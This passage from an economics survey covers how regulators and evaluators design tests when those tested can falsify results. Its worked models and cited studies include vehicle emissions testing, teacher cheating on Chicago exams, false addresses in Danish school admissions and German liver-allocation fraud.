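One assumption is that, for a car exactly at the legal standard, making it look like the best possible car costs at least as much as making it look like the worst, unless making it look like the best already costs 1 or more. This rules out an odd design in which the test rewards a bad reading and manufacturers of good cars have to falsify downwards to get it. Perez-Richet and Skreta show in *Supplement to Test Design under Falsification* (2022) that the same test is optimal without this assumption if manufacturers can only falsify upwards.

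Their example uses the states from earlier in the report, spread evenly between −3 and 2. The cost of upward falsification is

c(t|s) = |t − s| / (1 + |t − s|).

A jump of 1 therefore costs γ/2, a jump of 2 costs 2γ/3, and a jump of 4 costs 4γ/5. The regulator would get 0.4 per car with perfect information and 0 with no information.

### Raising the pass mark

Suppose γ = 2 and the regulator uses the obvious test, which passes every car that reads 0 or more. Raising a reading by less than 1 costs the manufacturer less than approval is worth, so manufacturers fake a reading of 0 for every car whose true value is between −1 and 0. The regulator therefore approves every car above −1, and her payoff is 0.3.

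Now suppose the regulator moves the pass mark to 1. Making a car at exactly 0 look like a 1 costs the manufacturer as much as approval is worth, and faking costs even more for any worse car. But faking is still worthwhile for a compliant car below the mark. For a car at 0.5, it costs 2/3 and approval is worth 1. Manufacturers therefore fake for cars between 0 and 1 but not for those below 0, so the regulator approves exactly the cars that meet the legal standard and gets the full 0.4.

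Perez-Richet and Skreta call the mark written into the test the operational standard, and the one the regulator cares about the baseline standard. They call faking by compliant cars productive falsification, because it raises the approval chances of cars that deserve approval without changing those of other cars. The higher mark works because a bad car needs more falsification than a good one to reach it, so a mark at the right height is within reach of only the good ones.

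### When the pass mark cannot go high enough

If γ = 1.3, the same approach is not enough. Even with the pass mark at 2, the best possible reading, a manufacturer can falsify the reading of a car at 0 up to the mark at a cost of 0.87. Doing so is worth the cost for every car above −4/3, and the regulator's payoff is only 0.22.

The regulator can improve on this by sometimes approving noncompliant cars whose readings are honest, so that their manufacturers have no reason to fake. Faking a reading of −1 up to the passing mark costs the manufacturer 0.975, which leaves a net gain of 0.025. If the test instead passes an honest reading of −1 with probability 0.025, the manufacturer does just as well by being honest. The regulator then approves one such car in 40 instead of all of them.

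The general test has a top approval probability p and an operational standard ŝ. A car that reads s passes with probability

p, if s ≥ ŝ,

max{0, p − γc(ŝ|s)}, if s < ŝ.

Below the standard, then, the chance of passing is p − γc(ŝ|s), which is what the manufacturer would have left after faking a reading of ŝ. It therefore gains nothing by faking that reading. Faking an intermediate reading t would leave it with p − γc(ŝ|t) − γc(t|s). By the triangle inequality, this is at most p − γc(ŝ|s), which it gets without faking anything.

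Every manufacturer below the standard with a positive chance of passing is therefore indifferent between honesty and faking a reading of ŝ. In the equilibrium that is best for the regulator, those with compliant cars fake the reading and the others do not. Compliant cars then pass with probability p, and noncompliant cars pass with the small probability set in the test.

No other test does better. For any test, let p be the highest approval probability it gives to any reading, and let ŝ be a reading that receives it. A compliant car is approved with probability at most p. A noncompliant car can always fake ŝ for a payoff of p − γc(ŝ|s), so its approval probability is at least that. The test above reaches both limits at once. If ŝ is a negative reading, the costlier-to-top property guarantees a positive reading that works at least as well.

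It remains to choose ŝ and p. A higher standard deters noncompliant cars more cheaply and costs the regulator nothing, so she raises it until a car at 0 would have to pay 1 to reach it, or until she runs out of readings. The top probability depends on s₀, the state for which the cars above it are worth 0 on average. In the example s₀ is −2. When the average car is noncompliant, as here, the best choice is

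p = min{1, γc(s_max|s₀)}.

The case γ = 1 shows why p may have to be less than 1. If p were 1, even a car at −3 would need a one-in-six chance of approval to deter falsification, and the regulator's payoff would be 0.216. Lowering p to 0.8 cuts the approval chance of every car above −2 by 0.2, but she loses nothing because those cars are worth 0 on average. The cars below −2, which are all bad, now have no chance of approval. Her payoff therefore rises to 0.306, although one compliant car in five fails.

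The example therefore has three ranges. From γ = 1.5 upwards, costs are high and the regulator makes no mistakes. Between 1.25 and 1.5 she approves every compliant car and a few others. Below 1.25 she also rejects some compliant cars. Applying the formulas gives the following payoffs per car:

| γ | Operational standard | Top probability | Cars approved | Regulator's payoff | Spent on falsifying | Manufacturer's payoff |
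|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 34.2% | 0.306 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 42.8% | 0.383 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 1 | 41.6% | 0.393 | 0.234 | 0.181 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 40.0% | 0.400 | 0.270 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 40.0% | 0.400 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 40.0% | 0.400 | 0.027 | 0.373 |

At γ = 1.3 almost no car has a true margin of 2, so nearly every compliant car that the regulator approves has a falsified reading. The noncompliant cars all have honest readings, and those with margins above −4/3 have some chance of passing. That chance falls from 13 per cent for cars just below the legal standard to zero at −4/3.

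The regulator doesn't need to commit to approving the cars that pass. Those cars are good on average, and the ones that fail are bad on average, so she will want to follow the result. But this works only if she sees just the pass or fail result. If the laboratory also sent her the reading, she would know that a car at −1 had passed by luck, and she would reject it.

### Why honesty cannot be built in

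Under the truth-telling half of the revelation principle, the regulator would pass every compliant car on an honest reading, so good manufacturers would avoid the cost of faking. A three-state example in the supplement shows how this approach fails.

Half of all cars are in state −3, a quarter in state 1 and a quarter in state 3. Making a car in state s look like one in state t costs |t − s|/5. Suppose the test passes only a reading of 3. Falsifying that reading costs 2/5 for a car in state 1, which is worth it to get approval, but 6/5 for a car in state −3, which is more than approval is worth. The regulator therefore approves exactly the compliant cars and gets an average of 1 per car tested.

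Suppose the regulator now builds the falsification into the test by passing readings of 1 as well as 3. Manufacturers of cars in state 1 no longer need to fake. But a car in state −3 can now pass with a faked reading of 1, which costs only 4/5, and manufacturers will do this for every bad car as long as the regulator trusts the result. When manufacturers faked readings of 3 for cars in state 1, a reading of 1 was worthless, so a bad car's reading had to be raised by 6 to pass, rather than the 4 that is now enough.

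This cannot happen with two states, because a bad car has no intermediate reading to use, and the regulator loses nothing by using only tests that no one falsifies. She does lose by limiting herself to such tests when there is a continuous range of states. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that every optimal test in their model induces productive falsification. Lacker and Weinberg had noted in a 1989 study of risk-sharing contracts that a contract that induces falsification can outperform the best one that prevents it. A later section compares rules that induce falsification with rules that prevent it when the sender's costs also count.

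### Who pays for the falsification

The regulator gains as γ rises and falsification becomes more costly, until her payoff reaches the full 0.4. The manufacturer's payoff rises, falls and rises again. When γ is low, increasing it lets the regulator raise the top probability, and the manufacturer gains more from that than it loses in falsification costs. When γ is between 1.25 and 1.5, the top probability is already 1 and the operational standard cannot go any higher, so a higher γ only makes falsification more costly and reduces the chances that the regulator has to give noncompliant cars. Above 1.5, the regulator can lower the standard, so the manufacturer needs to falsify less for good cars.

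So a manufacturer facing γ = 1.5 would be better off if falsification were either easier or harder. It would have reason to support much heavier penalties. Doubling γ from 1.5 to 3 would not help the regulator, who already decides perfectly, but it would cut the standard from 2 to 0.5 and more than double the manufacturer's payoff.

The makers of compliant cars bear the whole cost of falsification. At γ = 1.5 they spend 0.27 on it to get approvals worth 0.4, and the maker of a car that only just meets the legal standard spends everything it gains from approval. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), a later paper on tests with several criteria, describes the result as one in which even an agent who qualifies from the start has to exert effort to be approved.

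Perez-Richet and Skreta add a second loss to this one. After refunding the manufacturer's spending, they calculate how much more the two parties could gain together if the approvals were reassigned to the best cars. At γ = 1 this loss from poor decisions is about 0.15, which brings the total to 0.33. At γ = 1.3 it is less than 0.01, and the total is 0.24. At γ = 1.5 decisions are perfect, but the total rises to 0.27 because the manufacturer spends more on falsification for good cars. The total counts all spending on falsification as waste, although any part of it that is an expected fine goes to the government and is not lost to society.

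The US rule, which J. J. Keller (2025) reproduces, bans defeat devices on every new vehicle, however clean. A regulator who relied on productive falsification with these devices would therefore need good manufacturers to break the law. The tricks that the European test permits fit the idea better. If every manufacturer tapes up the seams, a regulator can set the pass mark to allow for it.

### What the result needs

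The argument for a high pass mark assumes that faking costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one. The Volkswagen case casts some doubt on this. In the model, the manufacturers who cheat on an ordinary test are those whose cars narrowly miss the standard, but some of Volkswagen's cars emitted 40 times the limit. Software that turns on the emissions controls for a test probably costs about the same to write however much the car pollutes on the road.

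Suppose that any falsification reduces the manufacturer's payoff by 0.8, however large the lie. Reaching a high mark then requires the same sacrifice for a bad car as for a good one, so raising the mark achieves nothing. The regulator can do no better than to pass honest compliant readings with probability 0.8, which leaves nobody a reason to fake and gives her a payoff of 0.32. A higher standard can help only if the expected loss from faking grows with the size of the lie. Fines could make it grow if they rose with the excess emissions, and so could the risk of discovery, since a car at 40 times the limit is easier to catch on the road than one at twice the limit.

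Costs might instead be convex, as Reynaert and Sallee assume in their model of gaming, so that each further step costs more than the last. Two small falsifications then cost less in total than one large one, which violates the triangular inequality. Say the cost is (t − s)² and the operational standard is 1. Under the graduated test, a manufacturer could fake a reading of 0.3 for a car at −0.4 at a cost of 0.49 and pass with probability 0.51, so some bad cars would get partly inflated readings. The regulator can prevent this by failing every reading below 1. Faking a reading of 1 is still worth the cost for good cars but not for bad ones, so the regulator again decides perfectly.

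The remedy stops working when bad cars can reach even the highest mark. The regulator then needs to approve some cars with a probability between zero and one. With convex costs, a small exaggeration costs almost nothing, so manufacturers will exaggerate whenever a higher reading raises the chance of approval. The formula then gives only an upper bound on the regulator's payoff, which she may not be able to reach. Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that some convex costs satisfy the inequality if they increase fast enough with the car's true quality. But this requires the same exaggeration to cost more for a better car, and it is not obvious why it would.

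The regulator also has to know γ. Suppose she expects γ = 2, sets the mark at 1 and passes nothing below it. If she is right, her payoff is 0.4. If γ is 1.5, cars down to −1 will pass and her payoff is 0.3. If γ is 5, compliant cars below 0.75 will fail because getting them to the mark isn't worthwhile for their manufacturers, and her payoff is 0.34. When manufacturers differ in gaming ability and she cannot tell them apart, any single mark will be too low for some and too high for others.

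Finally, the equilibrium depends on indifferent manufacturers doing what suits the regulator. At γ = 2, if those with compliant cars below the mark stayed honest, many of their cars would fail and her payoff would be 0.35 instead of 0.4. She can prevent this by reducing the chance of passing for compliant readings below the mark, even to zero, so that their manufacturers strictly prefer to fake. The supplement shows that the test remains optimal. The danger is greater at γ = 1.3, where her payoff would fall from 0.39 to 0.22 if every indifferent manufacturer faked, including those with noncompliant cars. Giving noncompliant readings a slightly higher chance of passing would keep nearly all of their manufacturers honest and barely lower her payoff.

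With both corrections, a car that reads 1.9 always fails, while one that reads −0.1 has about a 12 per cent chance of passing. Nobody with a compliant car would submit a reading of 1.9, so the rule does no harm in equilibrium, but a regulator might find it hard to defend to a manufacturer who submitted one.

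## Tests that can detect tampering: making a good grade worth less

Laboratory tests failed to detect Volkswagen's software for years, but people who alter exam papers leave more evidence. Each spring, pupils in Chicago's public schools take a multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Before the answer sheets are scanned, school staff "clean" them by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers, which gives them a chance to change some answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for signs of such changes in pupils' answers from 1993 to 2000.

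Jacob and Levitt used two signs to detect cheating by school staff. Gains from cheating don't last, so the scores of a class whose teacher cheats tend to jump one year and fall the next. The answers may also look odd, because many pupils share the same run of answers or because they miss easy questions and get hard ones right. Either sign can have an innocent cause, and across most classrooms the two are almost unrelated. But among the classrooms with the oddest answers, jumps followed by falls are far more common. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that staff cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year. After the school district attached more weight to the scores in 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others.

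The district then let them test the method. In spring 2002 it retested 117 classrooms, using a different version of the exam, its own trained staff and closely guarded answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt had sorted the classrooms in advance, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale used here:

| Classrooms | Change in reading score on the retest |
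|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| No unusual gain, suspicious answers | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip | −6.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | slight rise |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | −2.3 |

Classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains on the retest, so neither weaker effort on a test that did not count nor luck that would not recur explains the pattern. The retest mostly covered extreme cases, though, and the method is much weaker on mild ones. To test the method, Jacob and Levitt altered answers themselves. They detected only 4 per cent of the cases in which they had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, and fewer than 60 per cent of those in which they had corrected six answers for half the class.

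An evaluator who detects tampering can punish it, though Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which Chicago had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam. She can also use what she detects without punishing anyone, if the test has the right grades.

### Why seeing it is not enough

Suppose many students from one school apply to a college, and 30 per cent of them are qualified. The admissions officer gains 2 by admitting a qualified student and loses 2 by admitting an unqualified one. The school gains 1 from every admission. It can alter an unqualified student's paper to look like a qualified student's, and we assume for now that it loses nothing by doing so. The officer learns what share f of the unqualified students' papers the school has altered, but not which ones. This is overt falsification, as Perez-Richet and Skreta model it with two states. With perfect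 information the officer would get 0.6 per applicant, and with none she would reject everyone and get 0.

A perfectly accurate pass–fail exam gives her nothing. She is willing to admit the students who pass as long as f is at most 3/7, so the school alters 3/7 of the unqualified papers. Her exam then becomes the test that the car manufacturer designed for itself. The school gets 60 per cent of its students admitted, half of them unqualified, so her gains and losses cancel out. Charging the school for each altered paper does not change this outcome until the charge reaches the full value of an admission. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when altering is free, no other exam with two grades does better.

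The school is better off because the officer can see what it does. If she could not, nobody would get in, just as no car was approved when the manufacturer could secretly submit a safe prototype.

### A third grade

The officer needs a grade that is worth something to the school and that tampering destroys. Let a paper that reads as qualified receive a middle grade with probability g and a top grade otherwise. Let a paper that reads as unqualified receive the middle grade with a smaller probability b and fail otherwise. Choose b so that, if the school is honest, exactly half the students with a middle grade are qualified:

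0.3g = 0.7b, or b = 3g/7.

The officer is then just willing to admit them. Now suppose the school alters a share f of the unqualified papers. The middle grade still contains 0.3g qualified students, but the number of unqualified ones rises to

0.7[b + f(g − b)].

Because g is larger than b, any amount of alteration means that admitting the group with a middle grade would lose the officer money, so she rejects them all, even if she never threatened to. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this fall in a grade's value "devaluation".

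An honest school gets 0.3 + 0.7b = 0.3 + 0.3g of its students admitted. A school that tampers loses the middle grade however little it does, so it may as well go up to f = 3/7, beyond which the top grade would become worthless too. It then gets 0.6(1 − g) admitted. Honesty is at least as good if

0.3 + 0.3g ≥ 0.6(1 − g), or g ≥ 1/3.

The officer wants g as low as possible, because a higher g lets in more unqualified students. At g = 1/3 and b = 1/7, an honest school gives 20 per cent of its students the top grade and 20 per cent the middle grade, and fails the other 60 per cent. The officer breaks even on students with the middle grade and gains 2 on each student with the top grade, so she gets 0.4 out of a possible 0.6. If the school altered 1 per cent of the unqualified students' papers, its admissions would fall from 40 per cent of applicants to about 20.5 per cent.

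One way to run such an exam is to assign each student at random to one of two pass–fail papers and tell the officer which one the student sat. Two-thirds of students sit a perfectly accurate paper. The rest sit a lenient one, which every qualified student passes and an unqualified student passes with probability 3/7. The lenient paper is the test the school would have designed for itself, so the officer in effect lets the school use its preferred test for a third of students and withdraws that concession if the school tampers.

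### Many passing grades

The three-grade exam deters some tampering more than it needs to. A school that altered 10 per cent of the unqualified papers would get only 24.7 per cent of its students in, compared with 40 per cent if it were honest. The designer can use this slack by splitting the middle grade into many grades that lose their value one after another as tampering increases.

Label each passing grade m by the chance that a student who holds it is qualified when the school is honest. Write μ for the share of qualified students, here 0.3, and h for the chance at which the officer breaks even, here 0.5. Grade m falls to the break-even point when the school alters a share

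f = μ(m − h) / (h(m − μ))

of the unqualified papers. The cut-off depends only on how much the school tampers, whatever the mix of grades in the test. In the optimal test, the extra admissions from further tampering exactly match those lost through devaluation, at every level of f up to 3/7:

| Unqualified papers altered | Admitted, pass–fail | Admitted, three grades | Admitted, optimal test | Lowest grade admitted, optimal test |
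|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% | 37.1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 37% | 24.7% | 37.1% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 44% | 29.3% | 37.1% | 0.60 |
| 33.3% | 53.3% | 35.6% | 37.1% | 0.75 |
| 42.9% | 60% | 40% | 37.1% | 1.00 |

There is a single failing grade, which only unqualified students receive. The share of all students who fail is

κ = 1 / (1 + μ(h − μ)^(h/μ − 1) / (h(1 − μ))^(h/μ)),

or about 63 per cent here. Some 62 per cent of qualified students get the top grade. The rest, along with 10 per cent of the unqualified, are spread over a continuum of grades between 0.5 and 1, with most of them near the bottom. The officer gets 0.458.

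A test that failed more students would have to move some of them out of the passing grades. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the school would then benefit from some level of tampering, because it would lose too little when the grades up to that level became worthless.

Perez-Richet and Skreta's guarantee of half the full-information payoff follows from the three-grade exam. Repeating the calculation for any break-even chance h gives g = (1 − h)/(2 − h). The officer breaks even on the middle grade, so she keeps 1 − g = 1/(2 − h) of what perfect information would bring her, which is always more than half. The optimal test does at least as well. No higher guarantee is possible, because even the optimal test gets close to one half when qualified students are very rare and the officer is almost willing to admit everyone. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's numerical comparisons, three grades give the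 officer at least about 80 per cent of what the optimal test does, and in this example they give her 87 per cent. An exam board that found a continuum of grades impractical would therefore lose little by using three or four. With grades A to D, colleges would admit students with an A, B or C from an honest school, but only those with an A or B after moderate tampering.

### When tampering has a price

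If each altered paper lowers the school's payoff by c, the three-grade exam needs to give the middle grade to only (1 − c)/3 of the qualified students, and the officer's payoff is 0.4 + 0.2c. When c = 0.5, she gets 0.5 from this exam and about 0.53 from the optimal test. If she could not see the tampering, she could get at most 0.3, by failing half the qualified students so that a pass was not worth faking. The school's payoff under the optimal overt test falls steadily as c rises, whereas the car manufacturer's payoff with hidden falsification fell over one range and rose over others.

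Nobody falsifies under these exams, but some falsification can again be useful when there is a range of qualities instead of two. In the car example, margins over the legal standard are spread evenly between −3 and 2, and the cost scale γ is 1. When the regulator could not see falsification, her best test gave her 0.306 of a possible 0.4 and failed one compliant car in five.

Perez-Richet and Skreta improve on this with three grades. A reading of 2 earns the middle grade with probability p and the top grade otherwise. Lower compliant readings earn the middle grade with probability p and otherwise fail. Readings between −2 and 0 earn the middle grade with a probability just below p, and anything lower always fails. The manufacturer fakes a reading of 2 for every compliant car, and either grade gets the car approved. If it also faked a 2 for noncompliant cars, the middle grade would lose its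 value for all the manufacturer's cars.

At γ = 1, a p of about 0.085 is enough to deter this. Every compliant car passes, and the regulator gets about 0.366. If falsification is free, p has to be about a third and she gets 0.267, whereas a regulator who could not see the falsification would get nothing. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that this design beats the best covert test whenever falsification is cheap, but not that it is the best possible design.

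### How much the receiver has to see

If a school sends many students, the officer can detect tampering from the distribution of their grades, without catching anyone in the act. On the three-grade exam, an honest school has 20 per cent of its students in the top grade, and every 10 per cent of unqualified papers a school alters adds 4.7 percentage points to that share. The officer can also detect tampering from results gathered over time, if there are enough of them and the school keeps to one level of tampering. Sometimes the sender's conduct is visible, as when universities hire prominent scholars part-time to raise their rankings.

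The officer can infer tampering from grades only if she knows how many students are qualified. Suppose she believes that 30 per cent are, but in this school only 20 per cent are. The school can then alter an eighth of the unqualified students' papers and produce exactly the grades she expects from an honest school. She admits 40 per cent of the students, half of those admitted are unqualified, and she gains nothing. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect small errors in her belief to do little damage. Jacob and Levitt had a similar difficulty, because a large gain in test scores could come from a cheating teacher or an excellent one. They used the pattern of answers to tell the two apart.

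The officer also needs separate records for each school. If she sees only pooled results, one school's tampering lowers the value of a grade by less and other schools bear part of the loss, so each school has less reason to avoid tampering. In Chicago, where the estimates imply that more than nine classrooms in ten were honest, marking down the whole district's scores would mostly have hurt pupils whose teachers had done nothing wrong.

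Perez-Richet and Skreta assume perfect detection and suggest that devaluation should still work without it. The example partly supports this. Suppose the officer discovers the true f with probability d and otherwise assumes that the school is honest. A school that alters every paper gets everyone admitted unless she finds out, so on average it can expect a share 1 − d of its students to be admitted. An honest school can get at most 60 per cent admitted, because at least half of those admitted must be qualified. Honesty therefore cannot be sustained unless d is at least 0.4, and at exactly 0.4 the officer gains nothing from honesty. The three-grade exam can give her about 0.36 when d = 0.8 and about 0.30 when d = 0.6. Jacob and Levitt's detection rates for moderate cheating, which range from 4 per cent to just under 60, would leave her with little or nothing in most cases.

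### Turning the grades upside down

So far the school could only make weak papers look strong. If it can also make strong papers look weak for free, and the officer sees exactly what it does, it can defeat the exam by reversing what the grades mean. It makes every qualified student's paper look unqualified and alters 4/7 of the unqualified papers to look qualified. Half the students whose papers now look unqualified are qualified, so the officer, who knows this, admits the students who fail and rejects the ones who pass. On the three-grade exam, the school gets 51 per cent of its students in, compared with 40 per cent if it is honest, and the officer's gain falls back to zero.

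A modest cost prevents this scheme, which in this example stops being worthwhile once spoiling a good paper costs the school about 0.38 of the value of an admission. The scheme also fails if the officer observes only the distribution of grades, because she cannot distinguish it from a much simpler one, in which the school alters a seventh of the unqualified papers and leaves the good ones alone. If tampering costs anything, no school would choose the elaborate scheme when the simple one produces the same grades. She can therefore assume the school is using the simple one and continue to treat good grades as better evidence of qualification than bad ones.

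### Refusing everyone who tampers

All these designs let in some unqualified students. An officer who could commit in advance to an admissions rule could avoid this by using the accurate pass–fail exam and announcing that she will reject every applicant from any school that alters a single paper. The school would then alter none, and she would get the full 0.6.

The threat is hard to carry out if a school tampers anyway. Suppose it alters 20 per cent of the unqualified students' papers. Of the students who pass, 68 per cent are still qualified, and admitting them is worth 0.32 per applicant to the officer. To carry out the threat, she must give up that value and turn away qualified students who may have had no part in the cheating. A school that expects her to admit them anyway will therefore tamper.

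A separate authority could instead impose fines, which enter the model as part of the cost c. The accurate exam becomes safe once the expected fine for each altered paper is at least as large as the value of an admission. This requires an authority that reliably detects tampering and acts on it. Chicago's budget allowed at most 120 retests in 2002, while Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff in about 200 of the district's classrooms cheated each year. After the retests, the district opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

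## School places and organ waiting lists: rules under which falsifying never pays

Danish teenagers apply to high school by ranking up to five schools. Until 2011, regional committees chose among applicants to oversubscribed schools under vague instructions. From 2012, they had to choose by travel time from each applicant's registered address, which a family could change online. In *Playing the System*, Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2023) used this reform to measure how many applicants registered somewhere they did not live.

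They followed 147,903 applicants from 2009 to 2017 and compared municipalities where demand for high schools was highest with the rest of the country, where a new address brought little advantage. They measured the share of pupils who changed address without the rest of their household in the five months before the application deadline. The reform raised this share by 0.6 percentage points in the high-demand areas, from a base of 0.6 per cent. Most of the extra moves came in the last month before the deadline. Moves by whole households did not increase, nor did moves by pupils still two years from applying. The rise was 0.9 points among families with above-median incomes and 0.3 points among the others. About half of the extra moves were to a relative's home.

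In 2018 Copenhagen began asking parents for proof, such as a lease, whenever a minor registered a move alone. The extra moves there almost disappeared, which suggests that few of these pupils had really moved. In a simulation of admissions without the false addresses, more than a quarter of the applicants who had missed their first-choice school got in. *Strategic residential location choice* finds the same kind of behaviour in Vienna's registration data.

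Economists have designed admission systems in which families gain nothing by misstating which schools they prefer. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues prove that families can still gain by giving a false address, because the systems take each applicant's priority as given.

In Germany, falsified scores may have reduced the supply of donated organs. The country has ranked patients waiting for a liver by urgency since December 2006. In the summer of 2012 a newspaper revealed that doctors had falsified data to favour their own patients, and a medical commission found breaches at four liver centres, according to *Impact of gender and professional education on attitudes towards financial incentives*. Naharnet's *Organ Donations Fall in Germany After Scandal* reported that the number of organs donated fell by almost 13 per cent that year. The Local, a news site, gives 1,200 donations for 2011 and 864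 for 2014, figures that appear to count donors rather than organs.

It is hard to say how much of this decline the scandal caused. Ritschl, in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality*, describes a donation rate that was stable until 2011 and then fell, which fits the scandal. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* dates the decline from 2010, two years before the scandal. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* reports that public support for donation stayed high and that the number of people with donor cards almost doubled in a decade. Germans may have trusted the system less for a time, but a lasting loss of trust does not explain the decline well.

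Neither group faced much threat of punishment. Copenhagen rejected unproven moves but did not fine anyone for them. A German court trying one doctor held that his manipulations had not been punishable at the time, and the prosecutors appealed, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. An authority that cannot rely on penalties can instead change how it uses scores to assign places.

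### How fast the odds may rise

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, look for the best rule under which nobody gains by falsifying. Each applicant has a natural score s, the score she gets if she leaves the measurement alone. An applicant who shows a score of t gets a place with probability α(t). A place is worth 1 to her, and making a score of s look like t costs her c(t|s). Honesty is a best choice for everyone if, for every pair of scores,

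α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s).

A higher score must therefore not improve an applicant's chances by enough to make faking it worthwhile. If small lies are easy, this rules out a sharp cut-off, because applicants just below it could get over it with almost no effort.

In a constructed example, scores are spread evenly between −3 and 2 and admitting an applicant with score s is worth s, as in the emissions example. The authority therefore wants to admit exactly those with scores of at least 0. Raising a score by x costs x/2.

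Suppose the authority admits everyone who shows at least 0. Applicants down to −2 then find it worth faking a 0. The authority admits everyone between −2 and 2, who are worth nothing on average, and its surplus is zero. Raising the cut-off to 2 shuts out everyone below 0, as the higher pass mark did with cars, but nearly everyone admitted then has to falsify. The best falsification-proof rule instead lets the chance of a place rise in a straight line from 0 at a score of −1 to 1 at a score of 1:

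α(s) = (s + 1)/2 for s between −1 and 1.

Moving up one point gains an applicant half a place and costs half a place, so nobody has a reason to fake.

| Rule | Share admitted | Authority's surplus | Spent on falsifying | Left to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0 | 80% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cut-off at 2 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rising from −1 to 1 | 40% | 0.367 | 0 | 0.4 |

The last two rules allocate the same number of places. Under the high cut-off, an applicant with a score of 0.5 is certain of a place, but falsifying her score uses up 0.75 of its value, which leaves her 0.25. Under the rising rule, she has a 75 per cent chance of a place and doesn't falsify. But the authority then gives one place in eight to an applicant with a negative score and turns away one deserving applicant in eight.

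### Where the rise should go

Why from −1 to 1? Suppose the authority slightly raises the chance of a place for everyone who scores above s. Its gain is proportional to the total worth of those applicants, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call the cumulative surplus. In the example it is

W(s) = (4 − s²)/10.

Any rule that starts from zero and rises with the score is a series of such increases, which can add up to at most 1. Its surplus is the sum of the increases, each multiplied by W at the score where it occurs. W peaks at 0.4 when s = 0, so a sharp cut-off there would give the largest surplus. But a falsification-proof rule can have a slope of at most one half, so an increase of 1 must be spread over at least two points of score. The authority does best by spreading it from −1 to 1, where W is highest.

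This range is the growth interval, and W is 0.3 at both ends. If W were higher at one end, the authority could gain by shifting the interval toward that end. Equal values at the two ends also mean that the applicants inside it are worth zero on average.

Suppose falsification is easier, so that inflating a score by x lowers an applicant's payoff by only x/5. Raising the chance of a place from 0 to 1 would then take five points of score, but W is negative below −2, so the authority raises the chance only between −2 and 2. Even the best applicants get a chance of only 0.8. The authority withholds the other 0.2 because the average applicant is not worth admitting. If scores ran from −2 to 3 instead, the average applicant would be worth admitting, and the authority would guarantee places at the top and give even the worst applicant a chance of 0.2.

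Greater gaming ability therefore redistributes chances at first and reduces them only later. When the cost of a lie falls from x/2 to x/3, the growth interval widens to between −1.5 and 1.5. An applicant's chance rises from 25 to 33 per cent if her score is −0.5, and falls from 75 to 67 per cent if it is 0.5. Once the cost is below x/4, any further fall reduces the chances of everyone with a score above −2.

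### Small lies and large ones

In the example every extra point of exaggeration costs the same. Perez-Richet and Skreta distinguish two broader cases. Costs have increasing differences if, whenever s < r ≤ t < u,

c(u|r) − c(t|r) ≥ c(u|s) − c(t|s).

Going from t to u then costs no more for someone who started lower. If the cost depends only on the size of the lie, each extra point of exaggeration costs no more than the one before. Decreasing differences reverse the inequality, and each extra point then costs at least as much as the one before.

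Under decreasing differences, a large lie costs at least as much as the small steps that make it up, so a rule that deters small lies also deters large ones. The authority therefore lets α rise exactly as fast as the marginal cost of the first bit of exaggeration. If the cost is x², that marginal cost is zero, so α cannot rise at all. In the example, the authority would have to ignore the scores and admit nobody. Both sides would be better off with a cut-off at 1, which worked for the emissions regulator at this cost, because it would give the authority a surplus of 0.4 and leave applicants with 0.33.

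Under increasing differences, large lies are the main danger. In the emissions example with γ = 1.5, a lie of size x costs 1.5x/(1 + x), so the smallest lies cost about 1.5 per point. An authority that checked only that small lies don't pay would let α rise from 0 to 1 between −1/3 and 1/3. But faking that whole distance costs only 0.6 and turns a certain rejection into a certain place.

The authority therefore has to find the distant pairs of scores that matter. Match each negative score −x with the positive score x. Admitting the first applicant loses the authority x and admitting the second gains it x, so together they contribute

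x[α(x) − α(−x)].

The difference in brackets cannot exceed 1, and under a falsification-proof rule it cannot exceed the cost of a lie of 2x. Adding up these limits over all pairs gives a ceiling on the surplus. Scores below −2 have no partner, and admitting them only loses value. The following rule reaches the ceiling:

α(x) = ½ + 1.5x/(1 + 2x) and α(−x) = ½ − 1.5x/(1 + 2x), for x from 0 to 1.

Applicants who score above 1 are guaranteed a place, and those who score below −1 get none. An applicant with a score between −1 and 0 does equally well by being honest or by imitating her partner. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that a rule built this way also deters lies between scores that are not partners. The chance of a place rises steeply around 0 and flattens towards the ends, so the rule is closer to a sharp cut-off than a straight line is. An applicant at 0.25 has a 75 per cent chance and one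 at −0.25 has a 25 per cent chance, compared with 62.5 and 37.5 per cent on the straight line. The authority's surplus is 0.382.

In general, partners are scores with the same cumulative surplus, and they need not be equally far from the threshold. Perez-Richet and Skreta find them by treating falsification as a transport problem. The negative surplus at ineligible scores must be moved to eligible scores that hold an equal amount of positive surplus, and the cost of each move is the cost of that falsification. Because the cost per unit of distance falls as distance grows, the lowest-cost plan pairs scores near the threshold with each other and scores far from it with each other. Pairing −0.25 with 0.25 and −1 with 1 costs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, whereas swapping the partners would cost about 1.67.

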